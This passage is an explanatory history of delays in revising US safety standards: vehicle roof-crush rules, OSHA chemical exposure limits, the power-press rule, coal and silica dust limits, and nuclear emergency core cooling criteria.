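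Much of the disagreement depends on how large a neck force counts as dangerous. The General Motors team used a threshold of 2,000 newtons. Friedman and Nash cite tests by T. Sakurai of Mitsubishi in which a dummy reached that force after a fall of about 10 centimetres, which would hardly injure anyone. They argue that the threshold should be about 8,000 newtons, because the dummy's neck is much stiffer than a person's and registers about twice the force. Some impacts in the caged cars reach 2,000 newtons, which makes the roof seem to matter less, but none reach 8,000. One of the four impacts in the production cars also falls slightly short of 8,000, at 7,600 newtons.

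The critics' account of the timing is hard to reconcile with Moffatt's theory. But it is based on only four impacts, and the critics had to take some measurements from videotape because, they say, General Motors never released the raw data. Their comparison of the worst impacts also does not pair similar impacts, which the General Motors team had tried to do.

Investigators could not settle the matter quickly from crash records either. A more violent rollover crushes the roof further and is also more likely to hurt people for other reasons, and investigators could not separate the two effects without an accepted measure of rollover severity. An NHTSA study of 155 belted occupants found that the risk of head injury rose substantially when a crash removed more than 70 per cent of the headroom. Other researchers also found a clear relationship between roof crush and injury only when the crush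 was extensive.

The evidence for stronger roofs improved after 2005. With more years of data, NHTSA found a statistically significant relationship between roof intrusion and injury among belted occupants. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found lower injury risk in midsize sport utility vehicles and small cars with stronger roofs. The Institute's finding is better evidence than one based on roof damage after a crash, because the violence of a crash cannot affect how strong the roof was when it left the factory. Models with strong roofs may still differ from others in their drivers or their stability, which could also affect injury risk.

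### The 2005 mandate and the 2009 rule

In August 2005 Congress told NHTSA to upgrade Standard 216 "for driver and passenger sides". It set deadlines of 31 December 2005 for a proposal and 1 July 2008 for a final rule, and allowed the agency to consider dynamic tests but did not require one. NHTSA was already working on an upgrade and published its proposal that same month (Federal Register, 2005). It proposed to raise the force to 2.5 times the vehicle's weight, remove the cap for cars and extend the standard to vehicles rated at up to 10,000 pounds. It kept the test to one side of the vehicle, and estimated that the rule would save 13 to 44 lives a year at a cost of $88 million to $95 million.

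Manufacturers generally accepted a requirement that roofs withstand 2.5 times the vehicle's weight, if they had enough time, but warned that still stronger roofs would make vehicles heavier. Consumer groups mostly wanted 3.5 times, and they also wanted both sides of the roof tested. Several commenters pointed out that the Volvo XC90 already achieved 3.5. NHTSA tested more vehicles and asked for comments again in January 2008. As the deadline approached, several senators who wanted a stricter rule encouraged the agency to take longer. The statute let the Secretary set a later date after notifying Congress, and the new date was 30 April 2009.

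The final rule of May 2009 requires the roofs of vehicles rated at up to 6,000 pounds to withstand 3.0 times the vehicle's unloaded weight, up from 2.5 in the proposal. For heavier vehicles, up to 10,000 pounds, NHTSA lowered the proposed 2.5 to 1.5. In both groups, the roof must pass the test on one side and then on the other. NHTSA had planned to replace the 5-inch crush limit with a limit based on headroom, which some commenters said would be weaker for certain vehicles. It adopted the headroom limit and kept the 5-inch limit too.

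NHTSA's analysis of 4,030 rolled vehicles also undercut the industry's 1971 claim that most rollovers damage only one side. Roofs had crushed by an average of 7.9 centimetres on the side that hit the ground first and 10.9 centimetres on the other. Injuries were slightly more frequent on the second side, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agency answered the objection about repeatability by saying that the second test was meant to limit the damage from the first impact.

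NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent 135 deaths and 1,065 other injuries a year. Buyers would pay $69 to $114 more over the life of each affected vehicle, including fuel, for a total of $875 million to $1.4 billion a year. That is $6.5 million to $10.4 million for each death prevented, not counting the benefit of preventing injuries.

These benefits are small compared with the roughly 10,000 people who died in rollovers each year. NHTSA counted 667 deaths that a stronger roof might have prevented, after excluding people thrown completely out of the vehicle, people not wearing seat belts, and people whose worst injury did not come from the intruding roof. Public Citizen had put deaths from roof crush at about 7,000 a year. The group may have counted serious injuries as deaths, since its figure is very close to NHTSA's 2001 estimate of 6,934 people seriously or fatally injured in rollovers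 where they hit an intruding roof. NHTSA expected to save far more lives, between 4,200 and 5,500 a year, by preventing rollovers with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid.

The heavier vehicles got a lower requirement because of cost. To bear three times the vehicle's weight, the roof of a 5,000-pound truck has to be much stronger than the roof of a 3,000-pound car, and the heavier vehicles accounted for only 33 of the 667 deaths.

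Consumer groups had asked for a dynamic test, and some suggested as a compromise that NHTSA strengthen the slow test at once while starting work on a dynamic rule. The tests they recommended included the Jordan Rollover System, which spins a car on a spit while a section of road moves beneath it. NHTSA agreed that a dynamic test was its "ultimate goal" but declined to begin a rulemaking. Real rollovers range from a quarter turn to two full turns or more, so it was unclear which kind a test should reproduce. The agency also said that it lacked a sufficiently repeatable procedure, a suitable dummy and agreed injury criteria, and that solving these problems would take years.

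The last argument against waiting was that it would delay a rule that could save 135 lives a year. NHTSA had faced much the same technical problems with seats and left the strength figure alone while it looked for a better test, but for roofs it raised the figure using the test it had. Unlike with seats in 2004, it had a statutory deadline for roofs and a benefit it could estimate.

### The lag on each clock

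The three time measures differ widely for Standard 216. The first review came after about 17 years, if Kahane's 1989 evaluation of what the standard had achieved counts as a review. NHTSA did not formally ask the public whether the requirements should change until October 2001, nearly 30 years after adopting them.

The revision lag for the strength figure in cars was 37 years and five months, from December 1971 to May 2009. For light trucks rated at up to 6,000 pounds, it was 18 years, because the standard did not cover them until 1991. The lag for the plate's position was about 27 years. The second-side test, which NHTSA first proposed in January 1971, took 38 years to become law.

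NHTSA phased in the new requirements for lighter vehicles from September 2012. Nearly all of these vehicles had to comply by 1 September 2015, almost 44 years after the original rule. Most of the heavier vehicles had until September 2016, more than 43 years after the Center for Auto Safety asked NHTSA to cover them.

NHTSA put the stronger requirements in a new Standard 216a and kept the old standard in the regulations alongside it. It deleted the old standard, effective 6 July 2026, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 216; Roof Crush Resistance* (2026). The only comment came from the People's Republic of China, which asked for two more years for vehicles built to the old standard. NHTSA replied that the request was outside the scope of the rule and that full compliance with the new standard had been required since the 2016 model year.

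## US workplace limits adopted at the start: chemicals, power presses and coal dust

In 1970, Congress took much the same approach to workplace safety as it had to car safety in 1966. It wanted national standards quickly, so it told regulators to start with existing ones and improve them later. The Occupational Safety and Health Act made the Secretary of Labor responsible for the standards, and the Labor Department set up the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to do the work.

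### A two-year shortcut

Section 6(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, now in the U.S. Code under *Standards*, provided a shortcut for adopting standards. For two years, the Secretary of Labor had to adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards, unless he found that they would not make workers safer. He did not have to give notice, take comments or hold a hearing. Where two standards conflicted, he had to choose the one that protected workers more. According to Howard and Smith's *Occupational Safety and Health Law* (2021), this power expired in April 1973.

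Congress meant these standards to be provisional. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) quotes a Senate report that called it "essential that such standards be constantly improved". But the Act set no date for improving them, whereas the 1966 car law had required new and revised standards a year after the first ones. Under section 6(b), the Secretary "may" change a standard, and nothing happens automatically if he doesn't.

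OSHA used only a month of the two years it had, adopting a large package of standards on 29 May 1971 that included *permissible exposure limits* for about 400 chemicals. These limits cap the amount of a substance in workplace air, usually as an average over an eight-hour shift. Most of the figures came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private body whose members work in government agencies and universities. The Labor Department had already applied the list to government contractors in 1969.

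ACGIH updates its list every year, but Congress did not provide for OSHA to adopt later editions automatically, so the legal limits stayed at their 1968 values. OSHA said in 2014 that these limits mostly reflect short-term effects and do not account for newer research on illness from long exposure at lower levels. In 1974, Page and Munsing's *Occupational Health and the Federal Government* criticised the agency for not using the 1971 shortcut to ban nine known carcinogens, which it then had to regulate by the slower route.

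### What it takes to change a limit

Once the shortcut expired, OSHA could change a limit only through section 6(b), apart from a temporary emergency procedure. The difference is large.

| | Adopting an existing limit before May 1973 | Changing it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | None | At least 30 days |
| Hearing | None | If anyone with an interest requests one |
| Proof of risk | None | Significant risk at the existing limit |
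| Proof of feasibility | None | Technical and economic, for the industries affected |

The law sets deadlines for the steps in making a standard, but a federal appeals court held in 1977 that they were discretionary. If the Secretary asks an advisory committee for recommendations, it must deliver them within 270 days. He then has 60 days to publish a proposal and must allow 30 days for comments. If someone requests a hearing, he has 30 days to announce it and 60 days after it ends to decide. These periods add up to 450 days, or about 15 months, plus the wait for the hearing and the hearing itself. The 1977 ruling came in a case about a standard for farm workers' toilets and drinking water, which a petitioner had requested in 1972. In 1986 the same court found that OSHA had unreasonably delayed that standard.

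Much of the work on a standard comes before OSHA proposes it. The Act created a research institute, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), to recommend limits to OSHA. Page and Munsing cite government auditors who expected NIOSH to need six to twelve months to search the literature on a substance, three to five years for any new research, and about another year for review. When new research is needed, that adds up to about four and a half to seven years before OSHA begins its own work. By September 1974 NIOSH had sent OSHA 18 sets of recommendations, and OSHA had turned one of them into a final standard.

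In 1980 the Supreme Court made it harder for OSHA to tighten exposure limits. OSHA had lowered the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. It had found that benzene causes leukaemia and that nobody had established a safe level, so it chose the lowest level it thought feasible. The leading opinion rejected this reasoning and said that OSHA must first show that workers face a *significant risk* at the existing limit. It gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might consider significant, though it did not require OSHA to calculate an exact probability. OSHA has since treated one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant.

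The 1971 limits never had to pass this test, so an old limit that nobody proved safe remains law until OSHA proves it is dangerous. Congress reasonably wanted the first standards quickly and the later ones well supported, but together these aims gave a lasting advantage to whatever limits happened to be on the 1968 list.

OSHA must also show that a new limit is technically and economically feasible. A limit is technically feasible if a typical firm could meet it in most of its operations, using equipment that exists or that engineers can reasonably develop in time. It is economically feasible if it does not threaten the existence or competitive structure of an industry, even if some weak firms close. The Supreme Court decided in 1981 that OSHA need not show that the benefits of a limit on toxic substances exceed its costs. Presidents and Congress have added other steps, including White House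 review of draft rules from 1981 and small business panels from 1996, as Howard and Smith describe.

### The attempt to update 376 limits at once

Between its creation and 1988, OSHA issued 24 standards for specific substances. At that rate, it would have needed about 300 years to regulate another 428. In June 1988 it therefore proposed to regulate more than 400 in a single rulemaking. To keep the project manageable, it included only substances for which ACGIH recommended a stricter limit than OSHA's or for which OSHA had no limit.

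The agency finished in seven months. In January 1989 it lowered the limits for 212 substances and set limits for another 164 for the first time. It considered 52 more, leaving 51 limits unchanged and raising one, according to OSHA (1993). It did not consider another 168 chemicals in its tables. Many of the 1971 limits would therefore have stayed in force even if the rule had survived.

OSHA reviewed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms. It estimated that over 4.5 million employees were exposed above the new limits, and that compliance would prevent 683 deaths a year. It also expected 55,000 fewer illnesses or working days lost to illness (the court's opinion and OSHA's 2014 notice describe this figure differently). For most chemicals, OSHA looked for studies that found harm below the existing limit, then set a lower limit by judgement, often with a safety margin, without calculating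 the risk. About 90 per cent of the final limits were the same as ACGIH's.

Companies and trade associations sued, arguing that OSHA had considered too many substances too quickly, with too little evidence for each. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, also sued, arguing that many of the limits were too weak and that OSHA should have required employers to monitor exposure. Between them, they directly challenged only 23 of the 428 limits, but in July 1992 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down all 428.

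### Why the court annulled every limit

The opinion, published by Justia as *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations*, allowed OSHA to regulate many substances together. The judges also accepted that the health effects, including severe irritation of the eyes and lungs, were serious enough to regulate. But they held that each limit had to be supported by its own evidence, and hardly any were.

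For most substances, OSHA had summarised some studies and declared the risk significant without estimating it. The judges cited bismuth telluride as an example, because its new limit seemed to depend on one study in which animals showed almost no effects at several times that concentration. For ferrovanadium dust, OSHA relied on lung changes at levels many hundreds of times higher than its new limit. It cited no studies for aluminium welding fumes. The judges accepted that a regulator may make cautious assumptions when the evidence is incomplete, but said it must explain where its safety margins come from.

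Some limits were too weak by OSHA's own estimates. It expected that 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 workers would still occur under its new limit for carbon tetrachloride, and 40 per 1,000 under the one for vinyl bromide. OSHA said it lacked the time and resources to analyse these substances in detail, but did not claim that lower limits were infeasible.

The feasibility analysis had similar gaps. OSHA had mostly assessed costs and technology for broad sectors of the economy. The court wanted findings for each industry, because a sector might be able to comply on average even if one of its industries could not survive the new limit. The court also rejected a general four-year period for installing ventilation and other controls, since OSHA had said that most of the technology already existed.

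The judges acknowledged that a detailed analysis of 428 substances might have been impossible in the time OSHA had set itself. They told OSHA to ask Congress to change the Act if it wanted to use such an approach again. Their reading of the statute was coherent, but the remedy was drastic. In Multinational Monitor (1992), Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO said that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but that it should have left the unchallenged limits in force. OSHA went back to enforcing the older limits on 22 March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*, a training page for laboratory staff.

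### One chemical: the dry-cleaning solvent

Perchloroethylene is a solvent used to dry-clean clothes and remove grease from metal. OSHA first proposed lowering the 1971 limit to 50 ppm, then adopted 25 ppm. The risk model it used predicted 6.4 extra deaths per 1,000 workers even at 10 ppm.

If risk rises in proportion to exposure, 25 ppm would cause about 16 deaths per 1,000, and 50 ppm about 32. Meeting OSHA's benchmark of one death per 1,000 would require a limit of about 1.6 ppm. If the model was right, the 1971 limit was more than 30 times higher than a limit based on health alone would have been. The dry cleaners disputed that the solvent posed a significant cancer risk.

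OSHA said a limit below 25 ppm was not feasible. The union thought 10 might be achievable, and the industry said even 25 was not. The industry's case on technology was poor, because its own brief gave an average of 23.2 ppm for dry-cleaning shops with newer equipment. Its case on cost was better, because OSHA had compared the dry cleaners' costs with the sales and profits of all personal services, including funeral homes, barbers and photography studios. The dry cleaners said the true effect on their trade was more than ten times OSHA's estimate. OSHA had not analysed the effect on metal degreasing, the other main use.

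The judges could not tell from the record whether 25 ppm was too strict or too lenient. When they struck down the rule, the 1971 limit took effect again, although neither side had argued that it was right.

### After 1992

OSHA tried again on a smaller scale. In 1995 it and NIOSH identified 60 priority substances and selected 20 of them. At a meeting the next year, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's approach. The agency narrowed the list to seven substances, including perchloroethylene, and spent several years on risk assessments and site visits before deciding not to proceed with any of them. Exposure to some, such as carbon disulfide, had fallen substantially since 1989, and others would have needed too much further analysis.

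Nineteen years after it returned to the old limits, OSHA was still updating them one chemical at a time. In Senate testimony, Silverstein (2012) put the average time to adopt a workplace standard between 1981 and 2010 at seven years and nine months, and said that more than a quarter had taken over ten years. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health*, an audit by the investigative office of Congress, gives a range from 15 months to 19 years. Experts and officials told the auditors that the causes of delay included added procedures, strict review by the courts, and changes in OSHA's priorities, which took staff away from unfinished standards. The average covers only the standards that OSHA issued, so it leaves out those it abandoned, including the ones for the seven chemicals.

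By OSHA's own count, 95 per cent of its exposure limits had not changed since 1971 (OSHA (2014)). Those limits had therefore gone at least 43 years without revision. *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* (Johnson (2016)) quotes David Michaels, who then led the agency, as saying that it had set or updated limits for only about 30 chemicals since 1971, and that many workers' exposures were "legal, but not safe". OSHA had limits for about 470 chemicals, while about 8,300 were in significant commercial use, according to an industry estimate that the agency cites.

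The successful updates often followed strong outside pressure. In January 1974 B. F. Goodrich reported that several workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer after exposure to vinyl chloride. OSHA issued an emergency standard the same year. A union and an advocacy group petitioned OSHA in 1993 over hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, and went to court in 1997. They lost in 1998, but in 2002 the court ordered the agency to proceed. OSHA eventually set a limit of 5 micrograms per cubic metre, at which it still expected more than 10 lung cancers per 1,000 workers over a working lifetime.

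### The case for caution about new limits

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, wrote to the Labor Department in 2011 in support of updating the 1971 limits, and employers did not generally defend them. They objected to how OSHA went about updating them. The weakest entries in the 1989 rule support that objection, because a firm that has to buy new ventilation can fairly ask for better evidence than a single study in which animals stayed healthy.

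OSHA had copied ACGIH's 1968 list, but there was also a reason not to copy the newer one. ACGIH explained that some of its limits protect health, while others only spare workers from irritation or nuisance. It does not consider whether an industry can afford to comply. The court said that OSHA may use such a list as expert advice but must still make the findings that the Act requires.

Some employers also reduce exposure without a new legal limit, as OSHA found when it studied the seven chemicals. Since about 2013 the agency has helped them by publishing its own limits next to stricter recommended ones. But a survey of subscribers to *ISHN*, the safety magazine that published Johnson's article, suggests that only some workplaces use voluntary limits. Of the respondents, 85 per cent used OSHA's limits, 35 per cent used ACGIH's and 24 per cent used their own company's. Readers of a safety magazine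 probably take more care than the average employer, so the figures for all workplaces may be lower.

In defending the 1989 rule, OSHA argued that expert judgement was good enough for diseases other than cancer, because most researchers had built mathematical risk models only for cancer. The court replied that OSHA had managed to estimate the risks of lead poisoning and of lung disease from cotton dust. That is a fair answer for well-studied hazards, but less fair for obscure chemicals, which might have been tested in only a few animal studies. Strictly requiring numerical risk estimates for those chemicals leaves the old limits in place by default, whether or not they are safe.

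### A power-press rule that regulators removed

OSHA revised its 1971 standard for mechanical power presses much sooner, because employers found it too strict. These machines stamp metal between two shaped tools called dies. Operators often placed each piece by hand, and many lost fingers or hands. An employers' association estimated that 3 in every 500 operators suffered such an injury. This is apparently a yearly rate, since it roughly matches another estimate that put the risk at one in five over 30 years.

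The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, had kept a safety code for presses since 1922. The code already required employers to fit guards that keep hands away from the dies, or devices that stop the press when a hand is in the way. In February 1971, after six years' work, ANSI's committee added a requirement that employers also arrange the work so that operators never needed to put their hands between the dies, even to feed the press. This "no hands in dies" rule meant using automatic feeders or hand tools.

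The committee had approved the rule almost unanimously, but only as advice. Three months later OSHA adopted the code under section 6(a), which made it law, with a deadline of 31 August 1974 for the new requirement. The committee had not expected this, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *American Federation of Labor & Congress of Industrial Organizations* (Gibbons, 1975). When the Labor Department later asked the committee to reconsider, its members could neither agree on a revision nor reaffirm the rule.

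The Chamber of Commerce and a consulting group petitioned the Secretary to revoke the requirement, arguing that it was expensive and added little to the protection that guards and devices already gave. He announced the petitions in January 1973 and proposed to drop the requirement in March 1974. At the hearing, unions and press manufacturers supported keeping it, while companies that used presses wanted it removed. The Secretary removed it on 3 December 1974, three months after the compliance deadline.

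He gave several reasons, and the court found evidence for each. Operators would still reach into the dies to clear jams, and those on piece rates had an incentive to take shortcuts. Automatic feeders could also crush fingers. They were unsuitable for as much as 47 per cent of press operations, because some pieces were too large, small or flimsy. The cost would probably have closed many small stamping shops.

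In exchange, the Secretary tightened other requirements. According to OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA penalties, the new rule added safety measures that concentrated on reliable controls and on monitoring the press's brakes. From the end of 1976, the Secretary also banned one ineffective device, a rod that sweeps the operator's hands aside.

The AFL-CIO challenged the removal, and the court found the Secretary's reasoning incomplete. He had treated guards and the hands-out rule as alternatives, but the 1971 standard required both. He had shown that guards work well, but had not compared guards alone with guards plus the rule. He also had not explained why he removed the rule for every press when many could comply, or why he could not grant exceptions instead. The court sent the case back and told the Labor Department to give fuller reasons, but did not reinstate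 the rule.

The judges also refused to make the Secretary prove that any departure from a consensus standard would be an improvement. The union wanted that burden to protect a strict rule, but the judges pointed out that it would also apply whenever the Secretary tried to strengthen a weak one. They wrote that many consensus standards represented "only the lowest common denominator of sharply-divided opinion". They feared that requiring scientific proof for every change would hold back health standards in particular. In 1980 and 1992 other courts imposed a demanding burden of proof on stricter chemical limits anyway.

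The press rule was revised after only three and a half years, compared with more than four decades for most of the chemical limits. But the change removed a layer of protection, and the Secretary had not settled whether the new safeguards made up for it. The press rule had organised opponents from the start because it would have forced thousands of shops to change how they worked. The car standards of 1967 and 1971 required little of most manufacturers, who had no urgent reason to oppose them.

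### Dust limits and statutory deadlines

Congress wrote both an initial limit on coal dust, which scars miners' lungs, and a later, stricter one into law. By the usual account, the 1969 coal mine safety law set an "interim mandatory" limit of 3.0 milligrams per cubic metre of air and lowered it to 2.0 within three years. Because both figures were in the statute, the stricter limit required no rulemaking or proof of significant risk. The law scheduled no further reduction, and regulators did not lower the general limit until about forty years later, in 2014, when they chose 1.5.

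OSHA had no such timetable for silica dust in the workplaces it regulates. The dust comes from sand and stone and causes lung disease and cancer. NIOSH reported that the existing standard left workers at high risk, and OSHA began work on a new one in 1974. According to Silverstein, OSHA took 29 years to put a draft before a panel of small businesses. It had still not finished the standard when he testified in April 2012, 38 years after it began.

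In 1991 Congress took a stronger measure for a different hazard, infection from contaminated blood. OSHA had proposed a standard in May 1989 but had not completed it. Congress gave the agency until 1 December 1991 to issue the final version, and provided that the proposal would otherwise take effect as law. Opponents of the proposal could no longer keep the existing rules in place through delay, so they had a reason to want OSHA to finish.

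## Interim criteria for emergency cooling in US nuclear reactors

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) replaced its interim standard for emergency reactor cooling with a stricter one after two and a half years. The two main limits in the stricter standard are still in force more than 52 years later, although reactor fuel has changed and newer research shows that the limits may not always work.

A 1954 law required the AEC both to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. Walker (2000) writes in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* that these competing duties gradually damaged the agency's credibility on safety. In its early years the AEC judged each licence application separately, because the technology was too new for universal standards.

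### Why emergency cooling became urgent

Most US reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel, which consists of uranium oxide pellets stacked in thin zirconium-alloy tubes called *cladding*. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The emergency core cooling system must then pump in enough water to cover the fuel again.

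The water must also arrive in time. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases more heat and makes the cladding brittle. Brittle cladding can shatter when cold water reaches it, and the pellets may then fall into a heap that is hard to cool. The cladding can also swell and block the channels between the tubes.

Companies show that their emergency cooling is adequate by simulating a pipe break on a computer. The calculated cladding temperature must stay below a limit, so the strictness of the standard depends on both the limit and the assumptions in the model.

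By the usual account, two developments weakened the AEC's earlier confidence. Reactors grew much larger during the 1960s and produced more heat after shutdown, so engineers could no longer count on the containment building to hold a melted core. Then, in tests on a small model of a reactor, much of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe before it reached the core. The model was too small to prove that full-size systems would fail, but the result contradicted engineers' expectations. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), by the agency's historian, has one chapter on larger reactors and another on the emergency cooling dispute.

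### The interim criteria and the hearing

In February 1971 the AEC adopted a general requirement for "abundant emergency core cooling" but set no numerical limit. On 29 June it published four interim criteria, which took effect immediately. According to a later court opinion on Justia, the AEC said it was responding to changes in reactor design and to its own small-scale tests. One of the criteria limited the calculated temperature of the cladding to 2,300°F (1,260°C).

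On 26 November the AEC ordered a public hearing on whether to keep the interim criteria or replace them. Opponents of nuclear plants were raising the same objections in one licensing case after another, and a single hearing could settle the matter for all of them. By December the AEC was already considering amendments as well, as the *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972) shows. The report came from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advised the agency.

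The hearing ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and took up about 135 days. Agencies normally just collect written comments when they make a rule, but the AEC experimented with some courtroom procedures. Participants could question each other's witnesses and demand the documents they relied on, and the AEC promised to base its decision on the hearing record.

A coalition of critics, the Consolidated National Intervenors, used these rights heavily. By April 1973, it had spent more than 50 of the first 122 days questioning witnesses, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). The staff estimated that participants had received well over 50,000 pages of documents. These included internal memoranda, early drafts and consultants' criticisms, which the agency could legally have withheld.

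The documents and testimony revealed disagreement among the AEC's own experts. Two staff members who had worked on the subject largely disagreed with the staff's original position, and the staff put their views on the record. The staff also called 12 witnesses from two research contractors, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Aerojet Nuclear Company, and some of these witnesses at first disputed parts of the staff's analysis.

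The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) answered the intervenors' written questions under oath, though its members did not have to testify. In one answer, which the staff quoted, the committee conceded that some parts of the cooling analysis had not yet been proved to err on the side of safety. It still thought current reactors could run without undue risk if the AEC properly applied the interim criteria and its other requirements.

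### How the permanent rule differed

The AEC announced the final rule in December 1973 and published it on 4 January 1974. The rule is section 50.46 of the federal nuclear regulations, and an appendix sets out how companies must do the calculations. The last two rows of the table describe changes to those calculations that the AEC staff proposed in April 1973.

| Requirement | Interim criteria (1971) | Replacement |
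|---|---|---|
| Highest calculated cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Most oxidation at any point on the cladding | No separate limit | 17 per cent of its thickness |
| Swelling and bursting of cladding | Models need not include them explicitly | Models must include them wherever they predict them |
| Water flow through the hottest part of the core, in pressurised-water reactors | Average flow multiplied by 0.8 | A separate, more realistic calculation |

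The oxidation limit matters because damage depends on time as well as temperature. Cladding that stays just below the 2,200°F limit for too long can still become brittle. The staff based both limits on zirconium experiments in the hearing record.

It also proposed that operators of running plants redo their calculations within four months of publication. If the new results exceeded the limits, the operator would have to change how the plant ran as soon as it submitted the results, without waiting for the AEC's review. Carmakers got years to comply with the stronger roof standard, which never applied to cars already on the road. A reactor operator can often comply much faster, by running at lower power.

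### What drove the revision

The hearing was probably only one of several causes of the revision. The staff first set out most of its changes in October 1972, nine months into the hearing, after sustained questioning of its original position. But the AEC had already anticipated in the 1971 text that a combined limit on temperature and oxidation would replace the single temperature limit. The hearing may have affected how strict the new limits were, and how soon they came, more than whether the AEC adopted them.

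The staff could also draw on government and industry research, which it told the AEC was still producing new data. It said it would propose further changes if the data justified them. Without such data, specific new limits would have been much harder to defend against hostile questions.

Both sides had reason to want a decision because some licences were pending and others had recently been issued. In 1973 Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued the AEC for licensing 20 plants on the basis of the interim criteria (Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants*, 1973). The plants' owners had an interest in a rule that could survive a legal challenge. In May 1975, more than a year after the permanent rule appeared, a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut the plants or reduce their power (Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader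 v. NRC*, 1975).

The staff maintained throughout that the interim criteria were good enough for temporary use. The staff needed that position to justify letting the 20 plants run while their owners redid the calculations, so the position is weak evidence that the interim criteria were strong.

### Critics of the rule

The AEC had excluded the causes and likelihood of a pipe break from the hearing, and the intervenors objected that this made it too narrow. The staff replied that a rule on emergency cooling has to assume a break has occurred, and that critics could raise the other questions in licensing cases or petitions. This is a reasonable way to define one rule, but it left the intervenors to pursue those questions plant by plant.

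Critics later challenged the technical basis of the permanent rule. In 2002 Robert Leyse petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation when Congress abolished the AEC. He argued that the equations for the reaction between metal and steam ignored the complex conditions in a real accident, including very hot steam. The NRC denied the petition in *Robert H. Leyse; Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (2005).

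Ralph Meyer argued in 2022 that the temperature and oxidation limits do not stop fuel from escaping through burst cladding. He asked the NRC to limit the share of fuel rods that burst instead, to 1 per cent in a small pipe break and 10 per cent in a large one. In *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), the NRC agreed that the existing limits do not prevent such escapes in heavily used fuel, but it rejected his figures because he had not shown that they would keep the core coolable. He had taken them from German rules, which use them to limit the release of radioactive material.

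The NRC's studies predict that, under current operating limits, 1 to 3 per cent of the fuel in a core might escape in a large pipe break. The agency considers this too little to threaten cooling on a large scale, but accepts that the amount could become a problem if companies leave fuel in reactors for longer.

### Whether the permanent rule stayed current

The permanent rule became outdated even though it had replaced the interim criteria quickly. In the late 1980s the NRC did let companies calculate temperatures with a realistic model, if they also accounted for its uncertainty, instead of building pessimistic assumptions into every step. NRC staff cite a 1989 guide to such "best-estimate" analysis.

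Suppose, with invented figures, that a pessimistic model of a plant gives a temperature of 2,150°F, which is 50 degrees below the limit. A realistic model of the same plant gives 1,700°F, or 1,900°F after adding 200 degrees for uncertainty. The owner now has a margin of 300 degrees and could use some of it to run the reactor at higher power. The limit has not changed, and whether the public is less safe depends on whether the 200-degree allowance was large enough.

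The limits themselves did not change. A speaker at a 2007 NRC advisory meeting called them "the famed 2200, 17 percent values". According to an NRC research report, they came from tests on cladding that had never been in a reactor. Since then, companies have introduced new alloys and greatly increased *burnup*, the energy they extract from each tonne of uranium. Engineers did not yet understand well how such fuel would behave in an accident, so *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) went back to the 1973 hearing record to help interpret new tests.

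In a research programme begun in 1997, the NRC found that cladding absorbs hydrogen as it slowly corrodes in normal service, and that this hydrogen speeds up embrittlement in an accident. Old cladding can therefore become brittle before oxidation reaches 17 per cent. Oxygen can also enter the cladding from the fuel side, and under some conditions the protective oxide layer breaks down and oxidation accelerates.

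The agency has been trying to write these findings into its rules for almost three decades. In December 2008 an official told the advisory committee that the staff had begun work on revising the oxidation criteria a decade earlier (NRC 2008). The staff's research office recommended a new rule in 2008. In March 2014 the agency proposed one in *Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (NRC 2014), and the staff sent a final draft to the commissioners in March 2016. The commissioners returned it in April 2024 and told the staff to reconsider it along with other fuel issues and to take more account of how likely each kind of accident is.

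In the meantime, the NRC has relied on yearly safety assessments instead of new limits. In 2011 its staff checked each plant against the new findings and concluded that all could operate safely, and they have updated this assessment every year. The agency says the current criteria protect the public adequately "in conjunction with" these assessments. The yearly checks reduce the danger from the outdated limits, but they also make replacing the limits less urgent. Companies have also had little reason to press for a change. In response to Meyer's petition, they said new criteria would take a lot of work and divert resources from research on safer fuel.

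The AEC finished revising its criteria in two and a half years, while the NRC has been working on a revision since 1998 and has not finished. In the early 1970s, new licences depended on settling the dispute, but existing plants can now keep running under the old limits. New data alone cannot explain the difference in speed, because research was producing new data in both periods.

### The proposal of July 2026

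That incentive has changed, because companies want to use more highly enriched fuel and keep it in reactors for longer. In May 2025 President Trump also ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. The resulting proposal, from July 2026, is 553 pages long and combines 17 measures, according to Power Magazine. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency's regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies" (Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026)).

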